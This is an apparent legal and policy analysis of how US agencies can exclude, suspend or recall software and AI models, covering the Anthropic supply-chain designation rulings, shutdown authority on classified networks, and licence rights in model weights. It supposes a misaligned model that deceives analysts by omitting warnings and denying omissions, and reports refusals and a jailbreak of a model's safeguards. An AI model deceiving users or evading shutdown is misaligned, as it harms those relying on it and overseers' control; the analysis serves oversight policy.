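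CISA's order of 31 January 2024 on Ivanti's remote-access devices gave civilian agencies about 48 hours to disconnect them. Before reconnecting a device, staff had to reset it to its factory state, install corrected software, and replace the keys and passwords stored on it. A similar order would suit a faulty AI model well, because it would stop use of the model quickly but allow a repaired version to return.

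Neither directive applied to classified networks, because CISA has no authority over national security systems. The military had to issue its own orders, as it did for Ivanti.

### Orders to replace

On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security issued a directive against Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software. The department feared that the Russian government could exploit the software's deep access to computers, with or without the company's help. Civilian agencies had 30 days to find the software, 60 days to plan its removal and 90 days to start removing it, but the directive set no deadline for finishing.

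On the 90th day, President Trump signed a defence act that banned Kaspersky's products from the whole federal government from 1 October 2018. Unlike the directive, the act covered national security systems. It also covered products that Kaspersky had supplied only in part, so a contractor couldn't keep Kaspersky's software by building it into another product. Kaspersky sued, arguing that Congress had punished it without a trial. Federal judges rejected that argument because Congress was guarding against a future risk.

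Congress gave agencies longer to deal with the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE, whose equipment was built into many telephone and data networks. Under a 2018 statute, agencies had one year to stop buying the equipment and two years to stop contracting with companies that used it as an essential part of their own systems, even if the contract work didn't involve the equipment. The Pentagon still needed a temporary waiver for some low-risk purchases. A federal court in Texas upheld the statute in 2020.

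TikTok was easier to remove. Congress banned the app from government devices in December 2022. Two months later, the White House budget office issued instructions giving agencies 30 days to delete it. Agencies could make exceptions for national security work, law enforcement and security research.

The closest precedent for removing an AI model is the defence act of December 2025, which gave the Pentagon 30 days to order the AI of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, off its systems. The Navy had warned its staff against DeepSeek as early as January 2025, and there is no sign that military operations relied on it. The short deadline is therefore weak evidence about how quickly the Pentagon could remove a model it needs.

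After the Kaspersky case, Congress passed a general law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), so that it wouldn't have to legislate against one company at a time. The first exclusion order under the act's government-wide procedure came almost seven years later, in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded products of Acronis, a Swiss company known for its backup software, from intelligence work. Such orders can take time to reach contractors, because the standard contract clause requires them to check the government's contracting website for new orders only once every three months.

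| Product | Legal basis | What agencies had to do, and by when | Did it bind national security systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds Orion, 2020 | CISA emergency directive | Disconnect immediately | No |
| Ivanti devices, 2024 | CISA emergency directive | Disconnect within about 48 hours | No |
| Kaspersky, 2017 | Homeland Security directive | Start removal after 90 days | No |
| Kaspersky, 2018 | Statute | Stop all use within about 10 months | Yes |
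| Huawei and ZTE | Statute | Stop buying after one year, and stop contracting with users after two | Yes, with waivers |
| TikTok | Statute and budget office memorandum | Delete within 30 days of the memorandum | Yes, with exceptions |
| Acronis | First FASCSA order | Exclude from intelligence contracts and systems | Yes, those of intelligence agencies |
| DeepSeek | Statute | Pentagon to order removal within 30 days | Yes, the Pentagon's |

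Of these precedents, only the military's internal orders combine an immediate stop with authority over classified networks. The orders that bound national security systems usually came from Congress, which can't act within 48 hours of learning that a model is faulty.

### Claude in civilian agencies

Under President Trump's order of 27 February 2026 against Claude, the Pentagon had six months to comply. Civilian agencies acted almost at once, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The General Services Administration, which runs shared services for other agencies, immediately suspended all Anthropic models on its AI platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and by the end of the following week Treasury staff could no longer reach the models.

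A firewall can block a model that runs outside an agency's network, but not one whose weights are already inside. That explains only part of the difference. The Pentagon also depended much more on Claude, and the civilian agencies had less to do, because cutting off an outside service leaves no weights to delete.

### The two statutes used against Anthropic

On 3 March 2026, Hegseth used two supply-chain laws against Anthropic. One is section 3252 of title 10 of the United States Code, a defence law from 2010. The other is section 4713 of title 41, which is part of FASCSA, a 2018 act. Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls FASCSA "rarely used".

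| Element | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Head of the Pentagon or a military department | Head of any executive agency |
| Source of the threat | "An adversary" | Any person |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate |
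| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| Hearing for the company | The statute requires none beforehand | Notice and 30 days to respond, which can come afterwards if the need is urgent |
| Report to Congress | Yes, with a discussion of less intrusive measures | Yes |

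Under section 3252, the harmful act must also threaten the system's operation, for example by letting an adversary spy on or disrupt it. The Pentagon's regulations extend the exclusion to technology supplied for inclusion in a national security system, if tampering with it could endanger that system. They don't cover equipment that a contractor buys incidentally. The exclusion would therefore apply to Claude inside Palantir's Maven but not to Claude in a contractor's payroll department.

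Both statutes let officials refuse a company as a contractor or subcontractor, but neither describes how to switch off a program already in use. In Claude's case, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave that instruction in a separate memorandum. Under FASCSA's government-wide procedure, officials can also order software removed from systems, but only if a council of agencies recommends it.

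Hegseth's announcement on 27 February went further than either statute, barring every military contractor from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. The Huawei ban also covered contractors' unrelated business, but Congress had authorized it and given them two years to comply. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban.

### The California ruling

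On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic fell outside section 3252 because the law targets covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, and Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She reasoned that asking hard questions or insisting on its terms doesn't make a supplier an adversary.

The Pentagon had also broken its own procedure. Its regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, provided the assessment instead. He said his office had taken over assessments of AI after a reorganization, but nobody had changed the regulation. Hegseth stated that less intrusive measures weren't available, but he didn't discuss any in his findings or his letters to Congress. Lin thought the Pentagon had an obvious alternative. It could have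 stopped buying Claude in the ordinary way, and Anthropic had offered to help.

She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair hearing. The Pentagon wrote its justification one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Anthropic learned the factual basis only after it sued.

Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute who filed a brief for the government in Anthropic's other case, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another vendor, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to call the vendor an adversary.

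Lin set the designation aside and granted a permanent injunction. Her decision doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and her earlier temporary order had expressly allowed it to move to other suppliers. Anthropic could therefore lose its place on the classified networks even if it wins this case.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Under FASCSA, companies file challenges directly with the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. A company has 60 days from the notice of its exclusion to file (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed on 9 March, five days after receiving the notice. It did not receive the formal determination until 19 March, according to its brief (Anthropic, 2026).

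In April the judges refused to suspend the exclusion while they considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports. They weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial management of military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

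The D.C. Circuit issued the final decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), on 25 September. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the exclusion, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for treating Claude as a national security risk, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The judges cited tasks that Claude had refused and a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed Claude to be used in an overseas operation. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" supported by Claude might "fail to engage".

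The outcome depended largely on the meaning of the word "manipulate". Section 4713 covers anyone who may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that the whole phrase describes hostile acts, so Hegseth had to find that the company intended harm. The majority held that he did not have to, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

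The text gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts, and it referred to any person, whereas the older law refers to an adversary. But "otherwise" suggests that manipulation is similar to the acts listed before it, two of which are plainly hostile. Henderson read the law more narrowly. She thought Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and wasn't thinking of an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that under the majority's rule, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

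The majority also accepted that the need was urgent because the war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute, so the Pentagon could act first and hear Anthropic's objections later. The judges weren't persuaded that the Pentagon's continued use of Claude undercut its claim of urgency. Their reasoning is hard to reconcile with the six-month withdrawal, since a danger that couldn't wait for a hearing would seem to rule out another six months of use. The reasoning is more convincing if the danger lay only in future versions.

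The courts could reach opposite results about supply-chain risk without contradicting each other because they interpreted different statutes. But their findings on free speech conflict. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, while the majority found that the Pentagon had acted only because the contract negotiations failed.

The exclusion under section 4713 remains in force despite the California ruling, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation*. Contractors on defence programmes may have to find, report and stop direct and indirect uses of Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Courts seldom grant such requests, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the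 conflicting ruling improve Anthropic's chances. An appeal against Lin's temporary order had been on hold while the parties waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule.

### Updates as a ground for exclusion

The fear that a supplier might misuse its updates is reasonable, since the SolarWinds attack arrived through updates that customers had good reason to trust. The Commerce Department acted on this concern in 2024 as part of a wider ban on Kaspersky, prohibiting the company from updating its software on American computers from 29 September. Antivirus software soon stops recognizing new threats without updates, so the ban gradually made the installed copies useless. Shortly before the deadline, Kaspersky used its update system to install another company's antivirus program on many customers' computers, which surprised some of them.

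Kaspersky's software updated itself over the internet, but a new Claude model reaches a classified network only if the Pentagon accepts it. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the D.C. Circuit nevertheless relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could theoretically push updates.

The ruling confirms the part about training. In a passage that MeriTalk quotes, Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The part about updates rests on the law firm's summary, and "push" overstates what Anthropic can do. But a company that trains new restrictions into a model has to deliver them in a new version, so the court's reasoning about training raises the same concern about updates.

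To correct a model that omits warnings, the developer would have to retrain it and persuade the Pentagon to accept the new version. An official who distrusts the developer could describe those steps as an opportunity for manipulation and, if the law firm is right, use them as evidence for excluding the developer as a supplier.

How far this extends depends on the phrase "willing and able". Every developer is able to change the next version of its model, and Lin wrote that many defence technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. If ability were enough, the Pentagon could exclude all its AI suppliers, so willingness has to distinguish one from another. Anthropic had shown willingness by refusing to drop two restrictions. The Pentagon has much less evidence of willingness to cite against a developer that accepts every lawful use, at least until a safety correction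 makes that developer's model decline a request.

At the hearing in May, two judges also suggested a broader reason for exclusion. Katsas said that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. These remarks apply to all frontier models, as the government conceded in California. Questions at a hearing aren't binding, but these suggest that both judges saw unpredictability as part of the danger.

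The ruling also gives developers less credit for making repairs. The majority cited Claude's past refusals even though Anthropic had since resolved those problems, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Developers might conclude that the government can later use any fault they report and fix against them. The Pentagon is unlikely to exclude a company for making a repair it requested, but it could cite the earlier fault if the two sides later have a dispute over something else.

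An exclusion also makes the installed model harder to repair while the Pentagon is removing it. Suppose staff had discovered in May, while the Pentagon was still using Claude, that the model was leaving warnings out of its summaries. The Pentagon could have accepted a corrected version from a company it called a security risk, worked around the fault, or switched Claude off before a replacement was ready. Such a fault is more likely to appear the longer a withdrawal lasts.

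### A trusted supplier with a misaligned model

Suppose a developer on good terms with the Pentagon reports that a model on SIPRNet has become misaligned. The developer didn't intend this and wants to help. Section 3252 would be a poor fit, because the danger comes from the model itself and there may be no adversary.

Section 4713 is less clear about behaviour that training produced by accident. The developer did train the model, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling the Pentagon doesn't have to prove malice. But that ruling concerned restrictions Anthropic had chosen to build in, and a developer that produced a behaviour by accident hasn't obviously manipulated anything. The model itself probably isn't a "person" either, since in federal law the word normally means a human being or an organization.

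The two laws fit a fault that an enemy can trigger better than they fit a model that gives bad advice without outside help. If a certain phrase makes the model omit warnings, for example, a foreign intelligence service could put that phrase into documents it expects analysts to read. That would be manipulation by a person, and probably subversion by an adversary too. The Kaspersky directive rested on similar reasoning, since it didn't depend on the company cooperating with Russia.

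Even where the laws apply, they may lead to the wrong remedy. An official with a misaligned model wants to stop the faulty version and install a corrected one. Excluding the supplier would block future purchases, including the corrected model, but the installed copy could keep running until someone separately ordered it stopped. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures should prevent this. A cooperative supplier can help diagnose the fault, and staff can suspend the model without excluding anyone. Officials could also limit an exclusion to certain purchases or products, as section 4713 allows.

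The label would also do harm. Lin noted that the designation officially labeled Anthropic an adversary, and more than a hundred of the company's business customers contacted it with concerns about the government's actions. A developer that expects similar treatment has a reason to keep quiet about signs of misalignment until it is sure of them, even though an early warning would be most useful.

One safety advantage of an exclusion law is that it applies to contractors. The Pentagon can stop using a model on its own servers without a special statute, but it may not know which contractors' products contain the model. An exclusion order under FASCSA can require contractors to look for the model and report what they find. That power would be valuable for finding a misaligned model hidden inside dozens of products, even if the supplier were entirely trustworthy.

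A better order would work like a car recall, which requires the manufacturer to fix a defect without treating the company as an enemy. CISA's Ivanti order came close, but it covered only civilian systems. A similar order for classified networks could identify the faulty versions by the hashes of their weights, require contractors to search for them, and set the tests that a corrected version must pass. The supplier could then deliver the fix without first getting a ban lifted.

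## Who has the authority to switch the model off

Recalling a faulty model requires an official who can make the order binding on every network that runs it. Many people have the power to switch off a model on US classified networks, but it is hard to find a published rule that requires any of them to do so.

| Who | Source of the power | What it reaches | Usual trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander or system owner | Command of a unit, or responsibility for a system | The unit's own use, or one system | Own judgement |
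| Authorizing official | Risk Management Framework | One authorized system | Risk no longer acceptable |
| Agency head, usually through the chief information officer | Federal information-security law | The agency's systems, and contractors through their contracts | Security risk |
| Chief AI officer | The agency's own policy | Whatever that policy assigns | Breach of the agency's AI rules |
| Cyber Command and its network-defence headquarters | Military orders and Pentagon instructions | Pentagon networks | Software flaw, attack or ignored order |
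| NSA director, as national manager for national security systems | Presidential memoranda | National security systems in every agency | Security emergency |
| Director of National Intelligence | National Security Act and intelligence directives | Intelligence agencies' systems | Threat to intelligence work |
| President | Constitution and statutes | The whole executive branch | Any lawful reason |
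| Cloud provider | Contract, and control of the servers | The servers it runs | Contract terms or a government instruction |
| Developer | None over a deployed copy | Its own public service and future versions | Own judgement |

Most of these powers are older than frontier models. To use one, an official generally has to treat the model's behaviour as a security threat or an unacceptable risk. Commanders have more discretion and can tell their staff to stop using a model without anyone's approval, but the same copy may keep answering questions for other units.

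### Withdrawing an authorization

Under NIST's Risk Management Framework, the authorizing official who accepted a system's risk can later decide that the risk has become unacceptable and deny authorization, and the system then has to stop. Of the powers in the table, this one is probably the best suited to a misaligned model, because the official can consider any risk to the organization's work and doesn't need to find an attacker or a catalogued software flaw.

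However, an authorization covers a whole system, so withdrawing Maven's to stop Claude would also have taken away the map, the drone video and the positions of friendly forces. The official could instead keep the authorization and add a condition, such as a ban on any model file with a particular hash, so that analysts would lose only the language model.

An official's authority also covers only their own system. If ten agencies use the same model, ten officials may have to act separately. If each had an 80% chance of acting within a week, independently of the others, the chance that all ten would do so is about 11%. An official who authorizes a cloud the agencies share could act for all of them at once, again by attaching a condition to the authorization instead of closing the cloud.

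### Orders that cover a whole network

Federal law makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its national security systems. At the Pentagon, the chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued the detailed order to remove Claude. She also told staff to take Anthropic's products off the lists and markets through which the department buys technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. An official who can order a model removed from every Pentagon system can presumably also order its immediate suspension.

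Chief AI officers have less authority. They can probably remove a model from a platform that their own office runs, but whether they can remove one from other classified systems depends on the powers their agency has given them.

Cyber Command would probably act fastest. Its network-defence headquarters ordered action on the Ivanti devices within a day of the company's private warning. But it mainly orders patches and disconnections, and a disconnected server can still run a model for people in the same building. Cyber Command would have to order explicitly that the model stop answering.

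Only the President and the NSA director have authority over national security systems in every agency. The NSA director could issue an emergency directive about a faulty model that several agencies run, provided the director regards bad advice from a model as a security emergency. The Director of National Intelligence has similar authority within the intelligence agencies, and used it against the backup software company Acronis in 2025.

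### The President's order in court

Anthropic argued in court that neither a statute nor the Constitution authorized President Trump to order every agency to stop using its technology. The California court rejected that claim because the company hadn't shown that he clearly exceeded his authority. It still barred agencies from carrying out the order, because he had given it to punish Anthropic's speech. A presidential order to stop a model because it deceives its users would therefore be much easier to defend in court.

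The court also treated permanent and temporary measures differently. The agencies described their actions as "internal IT housekeeping", which courts would not normally review. The judge disagreed about the Pentagon and eight civilian agencies that had ordered an end to their use of Claude, but on that claim she ruled in favour of five others, including the Department of Veterans Affairs, which had suspended access "until further guidance". Those five still lost on free speech. An official who suspends a model for a few days to test it, and records a safety reason, probably takes little legal risk.

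### What the companies may do

The cloud provider's staff can shut down the program that runs the model, but they may need permission. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, sets policy for AI in national security work. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. In Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, reads this as a ban on "kill switches".

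A cloud provider cannot meet the policy as literally written, because whoever runs a server can turn it off. However, the memorandum lets agencies rely on contract clauses, which can make an unapproved shutdown a breach of contract. An engineer who learns outside working hours that a model is deceiving analysts would then have to find an official to approve the shutdown before stopping it.

The policy makes sense as protection against a company that might interrupt a military operation over a disagreement. An agency could keep that protection and still allow a quick stop by approving such a stop in advance. The contract could let the provider suspend a version if the developer reports a serious fault in it, and let a named official restore it at any time.

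### Rules written for AI

None of the main AI rules lists misalignment or a developer's warning as a reason to stop a model. The table gives the closest provision in each.

| Rule | Status in 2026 | Does it cover a model that summarizes secret reports? | Closest thing to a duty to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum NSM-25 and its framework, 2024 | Rescinded on 5 June | Not any more | Minimum safeguards for high-impact uses |
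| White House budget office memorandum M-25-21, 2025 | In force in June | No | Agencies must discontinue high-impact uses that lack the required safeguards |
| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons, 2023 version | Update due by 3 September, still pending in late July | No, unless the model is part of a weapon | Operators must be able to deactivate the weapon |
| Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, 2021 | Guidance, not a binding instruction | Yes | Real-time monitoring |
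| NSPM-11, 2026 | In force | Yes | Agencies must ensure that AI is controllable |

Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and its framework prohibited some uses of AI and set safeguards for others. NSPM-11 replaced both. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between the two memoranda. One difference, according to Nguyen, is that the old approach sent frontier models to a civilian standards agency for voluntary testing, while the new one has national security agencies test them.

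The budget office's civilian rules contain the clearest duty to stop using an AI system, but they exclude national security systems. NSPM-11 gave the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems until 3 September to write a policy for those systems that matches the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. If that policy copies the duty to stop, an agency would have to end any high-impact use that lacked the required safeguards. The agency could still keep a misaligned model running if the paperwork was complete and the tests had missed the misalignment.

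Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that people can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (Associated Press, *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans*, 2026). Commanders and operators must also use these weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war (Garamone, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, 2023). The directive repeats the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to deactivate "deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Misaligned behaviour is unintended by definition, so this principle is the closest any of these rules comes to mentioning it. However, the principle does not specify when anyone must deactivate a system.

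The directive also contains little about AI as such. It doesn't cover specific testing protocols for AI, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, but *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) still treated the update as pending on 24 July. Even a strong new version might not help the analyst who asks about a foreign port, because her model isn't a weapon.

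The responsible AI tenets apply more widely but aren't binding. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, asked officials on ten Pentagon AI projects how they followed the tenets. Three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that teaches staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The ten projects were a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. Still, a duty to stop a faulty model would achieve little if nobody monitored it. The Pentagon's September 2026 software instruction does make monitoring mandatory.

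NSPM-11 defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nguyen takes this to mean that agencies must be able to cut off an AI system the moment it goes wrong. As with the ethical principle, the memorandum requires the ability but leaves its use to someone's judgement. It also holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but that sentence refers to civil liberties and surveillance, so it may not cover a model that only gives false advice. The memorandum also promises "full confidence" that AI tools will be available when they matter most, which gives officials a reason to keep running a model they have doubts about.

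### A warning in the middle of an operation

Suppose a developer discovers that the version of its model that omits warnings also deceives users by answering no when they ask whether anything is missing from a summary. The same version is summarizing reports about the foreign port for a commander whose ship arrives there tomorrow.

The developer probably doesn't know about the commander. It can warn the integrator, the cloud provider and its contracting officials, who then have to find out who uses that version and get the warning onto a classified network. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response" to include technical malfunctions, but the published text never uses the term again and doesn't name an office to receive reports. The classified annex may name one. The network-defence headquarters would be a sensible recipient because it already sends urgent orders across the Pentagon.

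Once the warning arrives, the commander can tell staff to stop using the model and read the original reports instead. The authorizing official can suspend the model for the whole system, and the chief information officer or Cyber Command can suspend it for the whole department. In principle this favours caution, because any one of them can stop the model.

In practice, the commander may be the only one with time to decide. During the war with Iran, retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and might need less than four hours to prepare the next strike. If a model summarized the evidence for each target and distorted one summary in a thousand, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one distorted summary in a day. If an authorizing official took two days to study a warning about the model, it would produce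 about two thousand summaries before the official decided. A commander could keep using the model for supply lists and have people read the original evidence before each strike, but asking the model to check its own work would be useless.

The commander's superiors, up to the Secretary and the President, can order the model off. They can also seek an exemption to keep it on, as local officials did for their Ivanti devices. In the Claude case, Davies had the authority to decide on exemptions, though Hegseth, as her superior, could presumably have overruled her. The authorizing official is harder to overrule formally, because nobody else may accept the system's risk, but superiors could press the official to change the decision or appoint someone else to the role.

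The developer can't appeal to anyone with the power to stop the model. By its own terms, NSPM-11 creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company couldn't sue an agency for ignoring its warning. The company could go to Congress or the press, though Anthropic's experience would discourage that.

A better rule would suspend the affected version by default once officials had checked the warning's digital signature to confirm that it came from the developer. Without this check, an enemy could forge a warning and switch off the military's AI on the day of an attack. The commander could override the suspension for 24 hours by signing a statement that named the permitted uses. The rule would make suspension a duty rather than an option, while leaving urgent decisions to the commander.

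### Compelling a developer to supply a model

In February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept all lawful uses of Claude. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would exclude it as a supply-chain risk, or might instead declare it essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply the model. The California court later cited the second threat as evidence against the first, because a company that is essential to national security is unlikely to be a saboteur.

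The Act also lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work. This power is much better suited to a product the company already sells than to one it would have to create. Under the regulations, a supplier may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its two restrictions were such terms. The government could have answered that the Pentagon had long been buying Claude and only wanted to change the contract. No court had to decide the question because Hegseth chose to exclude the company instead.

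He nevertheless ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon during the six-month withdrawal, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help. Neither man named a law that required the company to help.

Such compulsion weakens one of the developer's few safeguards, refusing to supply a model it considers unsafe for the task. It could also speed up a repair. If a developer had too few engineers or chips to retrain a faulty government model quickly, an order under the Act could put that work ahead of the developer's commercial products.

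### Compelling a developer to withdraw a model

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Anthropic received the order that led it to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. Anthropic says the order required it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and its own foreign-national employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours.

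The government didn't publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on export-control regulations, which treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The regulations also let the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, with immediate effect. He finds this plausible but not certain, because a person who uses a model online never receives its weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to some remote use.

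The two sides disagreed about how serious the fault was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards and make it help with a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. In both accounts, the danger came from users tricking the model, not from the model being misaligned.

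There is no public report that the letter affected copies on classified networks, or that either model was on one. The letter probably had no direct effect there, because it restricted foreign nationals and the users of US classified networks are mostly American citizens. Anthropic also couldn't have switched off a deployed copy, and the Pentagon was already removing the company's products. The NSA had reportedly begun using an earlier Mythos model in April, but the court's account of those reports doesn't specify whether it ran on a classified network. The letter's effect is less clear on networks shared with allies, because a British officer there is a foreign national, though Anthropic doesn't control that officer's access.

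Such a letter could still delay the repair of a classified copy. Rozenshtein warns that a nationality rule might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault. If a government version had the same fault, its users would wait longer for a correction while their copy kept running.

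## Licence terms and rights in delivered model weights

A developer that has no technical way to switch off a delivered model might still have a legal right to recall it. Suppose the developer of the model that summarizes reports about a foreign port finds that this version deceives its users, and the agency ignores the warning. The developer could terminate the agency's licence and demand that staff delete the weights. Whether the agency would have to comply depends mainly on the contract. Even if the contract favoured the developer, a court would probably award it money rather than order the agency to stop using the model.

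### Software, technical data or a database

The government's rights in a delivered file depend on which category the file falls under. Most agencies follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), and the Pentagon adds a supplement called DFARS. The long-standing definitions in both don't mention model weights.

- *Computer software* means programs, which are instructions that make a computer perform operations, and material such as source code and algorithms from which someone could recreate a program.
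- *A computer database* is a collection of recorded data in a form that a computer can process.
- *Technical data* are recorded information of a scientific or technical nature, other than software. The FAR definition includes databases, so calling weights a database usually leads to the same rights as calling them technical data.

Commercial software is probably the best category for the weights of a standard model, though no definition settles the question. Changing the weights changes what the computer does, much as changing a program's instructions would, and the program that runs the model is useless without them. However, weights also resemble a database, because they are numbers that another program has to read. The table shows why the classification matters.

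| If the weights are | The government's default rights | Can the developer end them? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial software | Those in the developer's ordinary licence, as far as federal law allows | Yes, if the licence provides for it |
| Non-commercial software bought by the Pentagon | A licence whose breadth depends on who paid for development | No, the standard clause makes the licence irrevocable |
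| Technical data about a commercial product bought by the Pentagon | Use and copying inside the government, but not to manufacture more of the product | Probably not, as the standard clause sets no end date |

The first row follows FAR 12.212 and DFARS 227.7202, which direct agencies to buy commercial software under the licences that companies offer the public. The third row is hard to apply to weights because copying them to a second server might count either as using data inside the government or as manufacturing more of the product.

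A custom model such as Claude Gov could fall in either of the first two rows. Software stays commercial if it needs only minor modification to meet the contract's requirements. Anthropic could argue that Claude Gov is a minor modification of a product it sells to the public, but a government lawyer could answer that extensive retraining for classified work isn't minor. If the lawyer were right, the Pentagon's licence would be irrevocable, though narrow if Anthropic had paid for all the development.

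Parties can avoid most of this uncertainty by defining weights in the contract. They should also check which version of the rules applies, because the government is rewriting the FAR. The General Services Administration (GSA) has bought commercial products under a revised part 12 since 3 November 2025.

Some AI agreements fall outside these rules. Congress lets the Pentagon use "other transactions", which are exempt from most of the ordinary purchasing regulations, for research and prototypes. Anthropic described its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years, as one of these. The two sides negotiate their own rights in such an agreement, so they could include a right of recall, but no standard clause covers recall if they leave it out.

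### Access to a service and delivery of a copy

If an agency uses a model over the internet, the developer cuts off access when the contract ends, and the agency has no copy of the weights to return.

When a model runs on a classified network, its developer has handed over a copy of the weights, but often not to the agency using it. Amazon may hold Anthropic's weights and Palantir may sell the product that uses them, while the agency pays only for access. Anthropic's licence is then with its partners. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, cited Anthropic's "existing contract with our Prime contractor" in his memorandum against the company.

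Anthropic would then have to send its recall to the partner, which might be unable to comply without breaking its own contract with the Pentagon. Smaller companies face the same problem. The law firm Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and has agreed to the model developer's standard online terms, which it can't negotiate. If the developer withdrew the model under those terms, the company would be responsible to the department.

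### Ending or suspending the licence

Commercial licences usually let a supplier terminate if the customer breaks the terms. In a federal contract, however, the standard disputes clause requires the contractor to keep performing until the dispute is resolved. GSA's standard terms also forbid a supplier to revoke, terminate or suspend the government's rights on its own initiative unless the contract allows it. The supplier must file a claim with the contracting officer and can then appeal to a board or the Court of Federal Claims, where the remedy is usually money. A serious breach by the government, such as a long failure to pay, can sometimes release the contractor from its duty to keep performing.

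Termination for breach is a poor basis for a safety recall. When a model is misaligned, the fault is in the developer's product, and an agency that uses the model for permitted work hasn't breached the licence.

*Suspension for misuse* has the same weakness, since it wouldn't apply to a customer that used a faulty Claude for a permitted task such as summarizing reports. Anthropic would also struggle to prove misuse, because it can't see how the Pentagon uses the model.

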